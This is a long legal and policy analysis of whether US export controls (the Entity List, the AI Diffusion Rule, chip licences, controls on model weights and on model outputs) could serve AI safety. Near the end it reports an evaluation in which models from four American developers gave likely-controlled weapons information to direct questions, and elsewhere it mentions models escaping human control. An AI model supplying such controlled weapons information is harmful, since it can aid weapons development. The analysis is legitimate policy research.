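Unlike the foreign direct product rule, which mostly concerns products, the Entity List concerns organizations and people. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS can list an entity if there is reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts," that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will become involved. The standard is low, since BIS does not have to prove a crime or hold a hearing first.

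A committee chaired by the Commerce Department makes the decisions. Its other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 notice of new listings, the committee adds an entity by majority vote but removes or changes an entry only by unanimous vote. Any one department can therefore keep a company on the list. That would suit a safety control, because a laboratory could not get off the list by persuading just one department.

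Each Entity List entry states which products need a license and how BIS will treat applications. For many entries, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. Because BIS now treats advanced chips as subject to the EAR worldwide, an ordinary listing can block a chip that a British company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. With a "footnote 4" designation, BIS can also block slower chips and other goods made with listed US technology.

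A listing does not freeze a company's money, stop Americans from buying its products or shut down the chips it already owns. It also generally does not stop the company from renting chips in someone else's data center, although the November 2026 rule restricts such rentals for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

Subsidiaries are another gap. In September 2025 BIS extended listings automatically to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. In November it suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the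 suspension to January 10, 2027. Until the rule returns, a listed company can often buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. Relying on the list for safety is also risky because the government was willing to trade away part of it in a negotiation about something else.

### AI developers and a spyware maker

BIS has listed several AI developers, all for reasons connected with surveillance or military power. It did not cite poor safety testing in any of these cases. In October 2019 it listed the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the speech recognition company iFlytek, among others, over repression in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu AI, which develops large language models, for helping to modernize China's military through AI research. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025.

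The best precedent for a safety listing is NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, which BIS listed in November 2021 along with a smaller Israeli competitor, Candiru. BIS said the companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. NSO does not make AI models. It was listed even though Israel is a close American partner and the company was not helping a rival army.

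BIS listed NSO because it supplied a dangerous tool to customers who abused it. An AI lab that sold a powerful hacking model to anyone who paid would be in a similar position. The listing hurt NSO's finances as well as its access to American products. Later that month, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded its debt and warned of a possible default.

The comparison with NSO is weaker for a laboratory that merely takes risks. NSO's customers had already harmed people, and BIS could name the kinds of victims, whereas a laboratory that trains a very capable model without adequate tests may not have harmed anyone yet. The regulation allows a listing based on future risk, but officials would still need specific facts, such as test results showing that the model helps users make a pathogen. A general belief that the laboratory is careless would probably not be enough.

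### Could BIS list a foreign laboratory for recklessness?

The regulation would allow it more easily than the statute would. Section 4813(a)(2) covers foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security "and" foreign policy, and it ties the list to the harmful uses in section 4811(2)(A). Those uses include weapons programs but do not clearly include loss of control.

BIS worded section 744.11 more loosely. It uses "or" between national security and foreign policy where Congress used "and," requires only activities contrary to US interests rather than a threat, and does not mention section 4811(2)(A). Defenders of the wider wording can point to section 4812(b)(7), where Congress also used "or" when describing lists of foreign persons and did not mention the narrower purposes. They can also cite the appeals court's view in *Changji Esquel* that the department can probably list companies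 for the Act's other purposes.

On that view, BIS could probably list a foreign laboratory for reckless development, provided that US foreign policy opposed such development. It would have a stronger case with evidence that a specific model helped with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

BIS cannot put an American laboratory on the Entity List, because a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person under the definitions in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. BIS could in theory list a subsidiary incorporated in Britain, but the parent could move the subsidiary's work to the United States. This is the biggest limit on the Entity List as a safety tool, because BIS can list only some of the companies that create the danger.

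The word "end-uses" in section 4813(a)(2) might be more useful. BIS could restrict exports for a particular activity, whoever carries it out, as it has done for supercomputers in China. For example, a rule could require a license for chips that a buyer will use to train models capable of designing pathogens. This rule would apply to an American company's data center in Brazil as well as to a foreign laboratory, but not to a data center in the United States.

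### Where the reach weakens

The controls' reach abroad depends on foreign companies obeying them. No American official can seize a chip in a Taiwanese warehouse without Taiwan's help. TSMC complies largely because it needs American equipment, software and customers, and because BIS could punish it by cutting off supplies. In November 2026, BIS threatened to punish countries as well as companies for evasion, saying it would consider import restrictions, new license requirements and Entity List designations.

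This pressure works least in China. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. That claim follows from the foreign direct product rule, but it could do little to stop a Chinese company from buying the chips in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, an estimate that is now well over a year old.

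A factory without any listed American technology would be outside the rule. Wolf expects foreign manufacturers to move in that direction, since they can eventually remove American content and stop using American software and tools. He thinks unilateral controls almost always work in the short term, because American companies dominate these industries, but that their effect over the medium and long term is "fleeting." A safety control could likewise delay a dangerous project for some years, but each year would give foreign companies more reason to build machines that BIS cannot reach.

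Smugglers don't need to replace the machines, because they bring in finished chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (November 2026) put one smuggling scandal at $2.5 billion. If each chip cost between $30,000 and $50,000 as part of a server, that would be roughly 50,000 to 80,000 chips.

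That number is far below the more than 879,000 chips that the US government approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026, though the approved chips may not have shipped. The comparison is rough because the numbers cover different years and chips of different speeds. Still, it suggests that licensing decisions could now matter more than smuggling for how much American computing power China gets.

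Allied governments also limit the reach of US controls. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on some chipmaking machines in 2023, but Wolf testified in May 2024 that no other country restricted exports because a company was on the US Entity List. A German supplier whose product falls outside the foreign direct product rule could therefore sell to a listed laboratory without breaking German law. BIS has also made concessions to allies, exempting exports from a group of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands when it expanded control over foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024.

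Wolf found that most people he met at export control conferences in allied countries did not accept the security argument for the China controls. One remark he heard was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Many assumed the United States wanted to help its own companies, which Wolf denies. He also noted that allied export laws mostly cover items directly linked to weapons. A control on AI models that help make pathogens might fit those laws, but one meant to prevent loss of control probably would not. Officials who proposed either control would also have to explain the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule.

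## Could chip licenses cap the world's computing power?

Chip licenses cannot cap the world's computing power, because most of it is in the United States, where nobody needs an export license to buy a chip. Licenses can limit what other countries import, and in January 2025 BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have done this for most of them. The rule is the closest BIS has come under the 2018 Act to a compute cap, which is a limit on the AI computing power that a country, a company or a training run may use. BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked, but its text is detailed enough to calculate how much computing power it would have allowed.

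### Country groups and chip allocations

BIS required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and reviewed applications differently depending on the buyer's location. The rule, which is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts these locations into three groups.

| Group | Members | Policy on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No limit on quantity for companies based there |
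| Middle group | Most countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia | Probable approval up to an allocation, then denial |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Probable denial |

A company's nationality mattered as well as its location, so a Saudi-owned data center in Germany did not get Germany's treatment. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the middle group even included members of NATO and the European Union. In the US government's view, none of those countries had yet adopted similar controls on AI chips.

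Each country in the middle group had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would count only the chips it licensed from January 1, 2025. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). The allocation was equal to about 50,000 H100s, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same number. A country that bought faster chips, with a TPP of 40,000 each, would have reached its limit with fewer than 20,000.

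Iceland had the same allocation as India. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

Companies could import far more by becoming a "validated end user," a data center operator that BIS has approved in advance. Universal validated end users had to come from the group of closest partners and could build in many countries with one approval. National ones could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but needed a separate approval for each country where they built. A middle-group country could therefore receive chips through either type of operator.

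| Route | Limit | In H100 chips | Counts toward the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license | 26,900,000 TPP per company per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licenses | 790,000,000 TPP per country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licenses, with a government agreement | Up to 1,580,000,000 TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National operator | 633,000,000 TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
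| Universal operator | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and 25% outside the closest partners | Depends on the company | No |

American universal operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put up to 140,000 in Brazil and up to 500,000 in all middle-group countries together, but would have had to keep at least a million at home. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for this kind of requirement on where a company keeps its computing power.

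### Conditions on the operators

In exchange for their larger limits, operators had to accept conditions well beyond those of an ordinary license, most of them concerning theft. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to have guards patrolling at all hours or install an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to vet employees for ties to Chinese military and intelligence services, and could not depend on Chinese companies for advanced chips.

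The conditions for the weights of advanced models were stricter still. Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data out, and block anything faster, so that a thief who had broken in would need a long time to copy a large model. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of approved functions.

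These conditions would be useful for safety, since a developer cannot control a stolen model. But BIS did not require operators to test whether their models could help with a pathogen or evade human oversight. An operator could have met every condition while training a model that nobody had evaluated, as long as it did so in an approved country.

### What 50,000 chips can train

Suppose that a Brazilian company had bought all of Brazil's allocation and used it for one training run. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilization), times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If utilization is 40% and the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the company gets:

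50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That exceeds 10²⁶, the training compute threshold for BIS's new control on model weights. So one middle-group country's ordinary allocation would have been enough to train a model that BIS considered advanced. The results for the other limits use the same assumptions.

| H100 chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
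| 1,700 (one company's small orders for a year) | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | More than 4 years |
| 50,000 (a country's allocation) | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 58 days |
| 100,000 (a doubled allocation) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| 320,000 (a national operator in 2027) | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 9 days |

A limit on chips therefore does not set a limit on the size of training runs. The Brazilian company could have run its 50,000 chips for a whole year and reached 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations. It could also have trained with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's operations per second but leaves its TPP unchanged, because TPP already accounts for the number of bits. For still more operations, it could have rented chips in a neighboring country that had its own allocation and split the run between the two countries. Better training methods would also have let it build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

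A chip limit is also too broad, since a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays and a company training the world's most capable model both draw on the same allocation. An official worried only about dangerous models would rather restrict just the few largest training runs.

For someone who wanted to build the most capable models, a country's allocation would have provided about a quarter as many chips as the most powerful AI supercomputer had in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) identifies that machine as xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion. It also finds that the performance of AI supercomputers doubles every nine months. If that trend held for the leading machine, it would be about five times as powerful by December 2026, and the allocation would provide about 5% of its computing power.

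### Why the limits did not add up to a world cap

The rule limited countries and companies separately but set no limit on the total. Thirty unrelated companies in one country, each buying as much as it could without a license, would have received about 50,000 H100s in a year without using any of the country's allocation. BIS did not limit the number of national operators either. Three of them building in Malaysia could together have had 960,000 H100s by 2027, more than 19 times Malaysia's allocation. A universal operator's limit was a percentage, so it could build more abroad whenever it built more at home.

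Chips below the performance threshold did not use up any allocation. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a study of US AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, gave Nvidia's H20 as an example. Someone could still connect many of these chips, although a training run on them would need more machines and power.

The world's total computing power is hard to measure. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the 60 or so largest AI data centers, some still under construction, have the computing power of about 12 million H100s. Epoch AI put this at about 27% of the AI computing power in use worldwide, which implies a total of roughly 44 million. A country's allocation would be about a tenth of one percent of that. If all of the roughly 150 countries in the middle group had used their full allocations, they would have had about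 7.5 million H100s, or a sixth of the total, but most would have wanted far fewer than they were allowed.

A fixed limit also becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as the industry grows. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it grows about 11-fold in two years, but the allocation for countries stayed the same from 2025 through 2027. BIS let the limits for national operators rise eightfold over about the same period, so they would almost have kept pace.

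BIS set the operators' limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need, according to Gibson Dunn. The goal was more to keep foreign operators behind the leaders, however far the leaders went, than to cap computing power. A safety official might welcome the year's delay, but a limit that rises with the leaders won't keep anyone below a dangerous level of capability for long.

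The lag also made the rule unpopular abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, warned that well-funded countries in the middle group would resent being deliberately kept a generation behind. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, from the think tank Brookings, criticized the percentage limits. It expected each universal operator to use its full 7% in each of three large markets, for a total of 21%, leaving only 4% for the rest of the middle group. Countries that got little from the arrangement would have had more reason to look for suppliers outside it.

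### Limits on training runs

BIS wrote a limit on training into the rule, but it applied only to some buyers and places. Validated operators could not train a model above the threshold for controlled weights outside the closest partner countries. They also could not do so anywhere for a customer based outside those countries, unless BIS gave permission. The limit covered each operator's parent and subsidiaries, and it covered partial training, so an operator could not avoid it by doing part of a run in another country. Companies based in the partner countries had to make a similar promise about renting out their chips before they could import without a license.

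The published text did not impose the same limit on a company that bought chips under an ordinary license. The 2018 Act allows license conditions, so BIS could have written the limit into each license, but it did not say it would. The Brazilian company in the example could therefore have bought the 50,000 chips and trained its model without breaking the rule, although sending the finished weights abroad would have required a license.

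An exception for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, would have weakened the limit as models grew. Operators could fine-tune a controlled model anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, that would allow 2.5 × 10²⁶, more than a country's whole allocation could perform in 90 days. BIS also let operators run finished models for customers, and wrote that any restriction on this would apply only if the United States adopted an equivalent one at home.

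To limit training runs, a license would at a minimum have to require the buyer to report each large run, prove that the chips were still where the license allowed, and get permission before exceeding a set number of operations.

The rule already required some of this reporting. Operators had to send BIS an inventory of their chips every six months, and national operators had to include a list of customers. But an inventory does not show how the chips are used, and a company with 50,000 H100s could finish three runs of 10²⁶ operations between reports. A notice before each run, with the planned number of chips and days, would fill this gap for honest companies. To catch dishonest ones, BIS would need usage records. The rule required operators to log usage, keep the records for five years and open them to BIS on request, so officials could have checked a suspicious report, but only after the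 run.

BIS asked national operators how they would verify that chips had not left the country, and suggested measuring how long the chips take to respond to a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the response time limits how far away a chip can be. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 500 kilometers of the server and cannot be in China. A slow response is inconclusive because networks also add delays.

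Such checks would address smuggling, a serious weakness in any cap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, more than 13 times a country's allocation. But even a perfect location check would only show BIS where a chip is. BIS would still need reports or some measurement of the chip's activity to learn whether the owner was using it to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

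### Chips that stay in the United States

The largest gap comes from the definitions in the 2018 Act. Suppose TSMC makes 100,000 chips in Taiwan and ships them to an American company's data center in Texas. BIS cannot require a license, because a shipment into the United States is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The foreign direct product rule does not close this gap, because it only makes the chips subject to the EAR, without turning the shipment into any of the three.

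The AI Diffusion Rule included the United States in its list of closest partners. The listing mattered for companies' nationality, but it did not create a license requirement for chips going to US destinations such as Texas.

This gap covers most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, using customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Even if BIS refused every license from now on, it could affect only growth in the remaining 28%, and Chinese factories supply part of that. The US share also seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same Epoch data, puts the US share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

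The AI Diffusion Rule would probably have widened the gap. The White House said the rule would help in "keeping frontier training at home," and its training limits and its requirement that American operators keep half their capacity in the United States both served that goal. So the rule would have encouraged companies to train their most capable models in the one country where BIS cannot require a license for the chips. Having most large training runs under one government would help safety if Congress ever regulated them, but until then the rule would have moved risky training out of BIS's reach.

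### Ways around the gap

BIS could regulate some domestic activity indirectly, most practically by attaching conditions to what American companies do abroad. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Such companies want to build data centers in many countries. BIS could, for example, approve their chips for Brazil only if they test their models before deploying them anywhere.

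The AI Diffusion Rule contained an early version of this. Universal operators had to report their total AI computing power, including what they had in the United States, because BIS needed that number to check the percentage limits. An American company would have had to tell BIS about its chips in Texas to build data centers in Brazil. However, BIS promised not to demand anything from universal operators beyond the published conditions, so it would have needed a new rule to require safety testing.

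This approach depends on how much a company wants to build abroad. A company that found the conditions too burdensome could keep its data centers in the United States and accept slower service for some foreign customers. BIS would also have to justify each condition by one of the Act's purposes, which would be easier for a condition about pathogens than for one about slowing AI development.

BIS could also require licenses for foreign staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer is a deemed export, and AI companies employ many foreign engineers. If BIS controlled the technology for training very large models, companies would need licenses for those engineers, and BIS could attach safety conditions. But the requirement would depend on a company's staff rather than on what it builds. Even a careful laboratory would need a license if it employed one Canadian engineer, while a laboratory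 with only American staff could train anything. The requirement would also not limit chips, since an engineer can run a program on a chip without learning how the chip is made. BIS avoided this route in the AI Diffusion Rule, exempting the permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its closest partners from the deemed export requirement for model weights.

A more drastic option would be to restrict exports of chip designs. When an American company sends a chip design to a factory in Taiwan, it exports technology, even if every finished chip comes back to the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license for this technology worldwide, but exempted private manufacturers as long as their chips were not going to customers from arms-embargoed countries. Exporters had to keep count of the controlled items entering and leaving each facility. BIS could in theory narrow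 the exemption to cover only chips for data centers that met safety conditions, including those in the United States. This would give BIS great leverage because, as 何 reports, almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory assembles the finished processor.

This would be a very aggressive use of the Act. BIS would be using a license for a design to control a sale between two American companies, a kind of transaction Congress left out of the Act's definitions. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Act's instruction to maintain American leadership in technology. Chip companies would also respond by moving more production and packaging to the United States, which would remove the export that gives BIS its leverage.

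### Controls on what Americans do

One part of the Act does apply inside the United States even when nothing is exported. Section 4812(a)(2) of the U.S. Code requires the President to control the activities of "United States persons, wherever located," which includes companies as well as individuals. But Congress limited this to activities relating to six things, none of which is training an AI model: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

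BIS has read the list broadly before. Its regulations require Americans to get a license to "support" certain uses, and LawAI describes the definition of support as extremely broad. It includes any contract, service or job that a person knows may assist or benefit the prohibited use. BIS also requires a license for Americans who help develop or produce certain advanced chips in China. Chips are not on Congress's list either, but BIS reasoned that the work could support weapons programs or military intelligence.

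To use the same reasoning for a training run in Texas, BIS would have to argue that training the model may assist someone's biological weapon or a foreign army. That might work if a company knew that a particular customer wanted the model for such a purpose. The argument would be weak against a company training a general model for ordinary customers, because the statute requires a connection with a specific weapon or service, and the company would not know of any. It would fail for a model that might escape human control, because that danger need not involve a weapon or foreign service.

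### What other laws could add

LawAI concluded that existing powers could not deliver full oversight in a 2024 survey that covered far more than export controls. Several of the other powers could cover part of what export controls miss within the United States.

| Existing power | What it could do inside the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, reporting | Make developers report large training runs and safety tests | Officials had mostly used it for one-time surveys of industries |
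| Defense Production Act, allocation | Direct chips to companies that meet safety conditions | The government has not used allocation since the Cold War |
| IEEPA | Make laboratories pass safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad | Needs an emergency that comes largely from abroad |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require contractors to follow safety practices | A company can refuse federal money |
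| Federal Trade Commission Act | Punish unfair or deceptive practices, and require better ones in settlements | Designed for consumer protection, one case at a time |

The closest domestic equivalent of a chip license is the allocation power in the Defense Production Act. BIS administers the regulations for that power, so in theory it could allocate chips within the United States as well as license their export. LawAI called allocating chips this way unprecedentedly aggressive and thought it unlikely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to have its own orders for masks and ventilators filled ahead of others. The Biden administration never used the allocation power.

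Since LawAI wrote its survey, the government has gone further in controlling exports, with the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 action against two American models. But it has pulled back at home. LawAI described a reporting requirement for developers as already in use, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

A law to close the domestic gap in the 2018 Act might be short. In December 2022, Congress extended the controls on Americans' activities to foreign security services by inserting two words into the list of covered activities. Congress could add large training runs to that list as a seventh category, and BIS could then require a license for a run in Texas under its existing procedures. Congress would also need to change the purposes of the Act, which now include American leadership in the same technology.

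## Can the same law control AI models and remote access to chips?

The 2018 Act gives BIS a good legal basis for controlling secret model weights, because a company can send them abroad much as it would send a blueprint. The basis is weaker for weights that anyone can download and for a foreign customer's use of a model over the internet. BIS controls rented chips in foreign data centers by requiring licenses for the chips rather than for the rental.

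| Object | Is there an export? | Main obstacle to a control |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights sent abroad | Yes | BIS removed its only classification for them in November 2026 |
| Published weights | Yes, but the EAR exempt them | The exemption, and possibly the First Amendment |
| A model's answer to a foreign user | Yes, if the answer contains controlled technology | Nobody can reliably tell which answers do |
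| Use of a model over the internet | Probably not | BIS's own past opinions and definitions |
| Rental of chips in a foreign data center | Not in itself | BIS has to control the chips instead |

### Closed weights

Closed weights are weights that a developer keeps secret, so customers can use the model but cannot copy it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers them the most straightforward fit for export controls. A file of weights sent from San Francisco to a data center in Tokyo leaves the country just as engineering drawings would.

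The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified model weights as technology in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS created classification 4E091 for them, in which "4" stands for computers and "E" for technology. This matters because the deemed export rule applies to technology and source code, but not to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. If BIS had classified weights as object code, a laboratory could have shown them to any foreign engineer on its American staff without a license.

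According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), BIS required a license to send closed weights anywhere in the world if the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. This threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows the number before it tests the model, and officials can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. But it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could train a model on pathogen data with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and send it abroad without a license, while a model above the threshold with no special skill in biology would need one. As training methods improved, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

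BIS also left out any closed model less powerful than the best published one. This makes sense if the goal is to stay ahead of rivals, who could download the published model. But it is a strange rule for safety, because each powerful open release would have loosened the controls on closed models too.

In the same rule, BIS added a warning for cloud companies to its list of "red flags," the signs that should make an exporter ask more questions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Suppose a cloud provider in Texas trains an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hands over the weights. The handover is not an export, but the subsidiary could send the weights to its parent.

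Since BIS removed 4E091, a developer can generally send closed weights to most countries without a license, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the developer knows of a prohibited use. BIS could restore the control quickly by writing to individual companies or, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests, by using classification 0Y521. This category temporarily holds products that BIS wants to control before it has decided how to classify them permanently. In January 2020, BIS used it for programs that train neural networks to analyze aerial and satellite images, which LawAI cites as an existing control on AI software.

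Export controls on model weights would serve safety because anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards. However, a license requirement binds only people who apply for licenses, and thieves will not, so the security conditions that BIS attaches to a license may matter more than the license itself.

### Weights that anyone can download

The control on model weights, 4E091, had a gap because the EAR generally exempt published software and technology. While 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer needed a license to email its best model's weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, but not to post them publicly.

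Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption for a closed model because the model was widely available. That seems doubtful, since the exemption is for things that people can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic had not given any users the weights.

The exemption for published information is in section 734.7 of the EAR, not in the 2018 Act, so BIS could narrow it without asking Congress. BIS already makes exceptions to it for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. The gun files remain under US control even after someone posts them on the internet. Model weights resemble them in that a user can load the weights into a machine and get a working product without understanding how it works.

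A similar exception for weights would give BIS unusual power inside the United States. LawAI notes that posting non-public data on the internet can count as an export, because foreigners can download it. An American company with an all-American staff would then need a license to publish a model, even though it could train the model without one. The license would protect very little if foreign companies were publishing comparable models.

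#### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Requiring a license to publish weights would also raise the constitutional question of whether publishing code is speech. Courts faced this question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption programs. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint.

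*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption method he had written as an academic project. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a license, and he argued that he could not even discuss the method freely at conferences. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. A panel of the appeals court ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding on any other court.

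*Junger v. Daley* involved the EAR directly. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, and the Commerce Department told him he needed a license for some of them. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed, without striking down the license requirement. It also indicated that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses.

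Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on the difference between source code, which people write and read, and object code, which mainly instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since a training process produces them and people don't read them to learn an author's opinion. On this view, requiring a license to publish weights restricts the spread of a tool rather than the exchange of ideas.

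The argument is plausible but has some weak points:

- Mark and Scher read the *Bernstein* appeals court as denying protection to object code, but the panel limited its ruling to source code and left the question open.
- The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers used source code to communicate with each other. AI researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, and publish their own so that others can check their results.
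- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that even object code can be speech.

The *Corley* court still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. BIS would probably make a similar argument about model weights. Its case would be stronger if it required licenses only for models that tests had shown to be dangerous, decided applications quickly and let developers appeal. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing models could survive even if the First Amendment applies, as long as the system has procedural safeguards. Controls on chips don't raise this First Amendment problem, because chips are not speech.

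### Answers that contain controlled technology

BIS could also look at what a model writes. Whether information counts as technology under the EAR depends on its content, not on who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an AI model's answer can therefore be controlled. If an American model gives an engineer in Iran a usable design for a controlled radar part, the information has left the United States just as if an American engineer had emailed it.

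The Law Reform Institute tested whether models can produce such answers, working with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons and other military products. The researchers asked models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of weapons, without using jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Every model gave information that the researchers judged likely to be controlled in at least one category.

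Nobody built anything from the test's answers to check that they were correct. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the institute withheld the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules. The questions concerned weapons under the ITAR, not the civilian and dual-use products that BIS controls under the 2018 Act. The legal theory is similar under both sets of rules, but the results do not show how often models produce technology that BIS controls.

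The EAR may also cover less than the theory suggests. Mayer Brown points out that Congress defined technology as information "necessary" for developing or using an item, while the EAR use the word "required." BIS counts technology as required only if it is peculiarly responsible for a product's controlled performance. An explanation of how transistors work would not count, but a detailed design for a chip above BIS's performance threshold could.

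#### Who would be responsible?

Just Security concludes that if a model's answer to a foreign user is an export, the exporter is most likely the company that built the model and gave the user access, because the user is the recipient. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked its model into answering.

The exemption for published information would cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public websites. Just Security argues that it would not cover them all, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains. It also argues that an answer to one customer is not a publication, even if the model that wrote it is open to the public.

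Companies could not easily comply. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and the license requirement depends on who receives it. Sharing it with a Canadian in Canada might require no license, while sharing it with a South African in the United States would, and a Russian in Russia might not be able to get it at all. A model answers within seconds and often cannot verify where its user is. If a company blocked every answer that might be controlled, its model would be much less useful to engineers and scientists, and users could switch to Chinese models.

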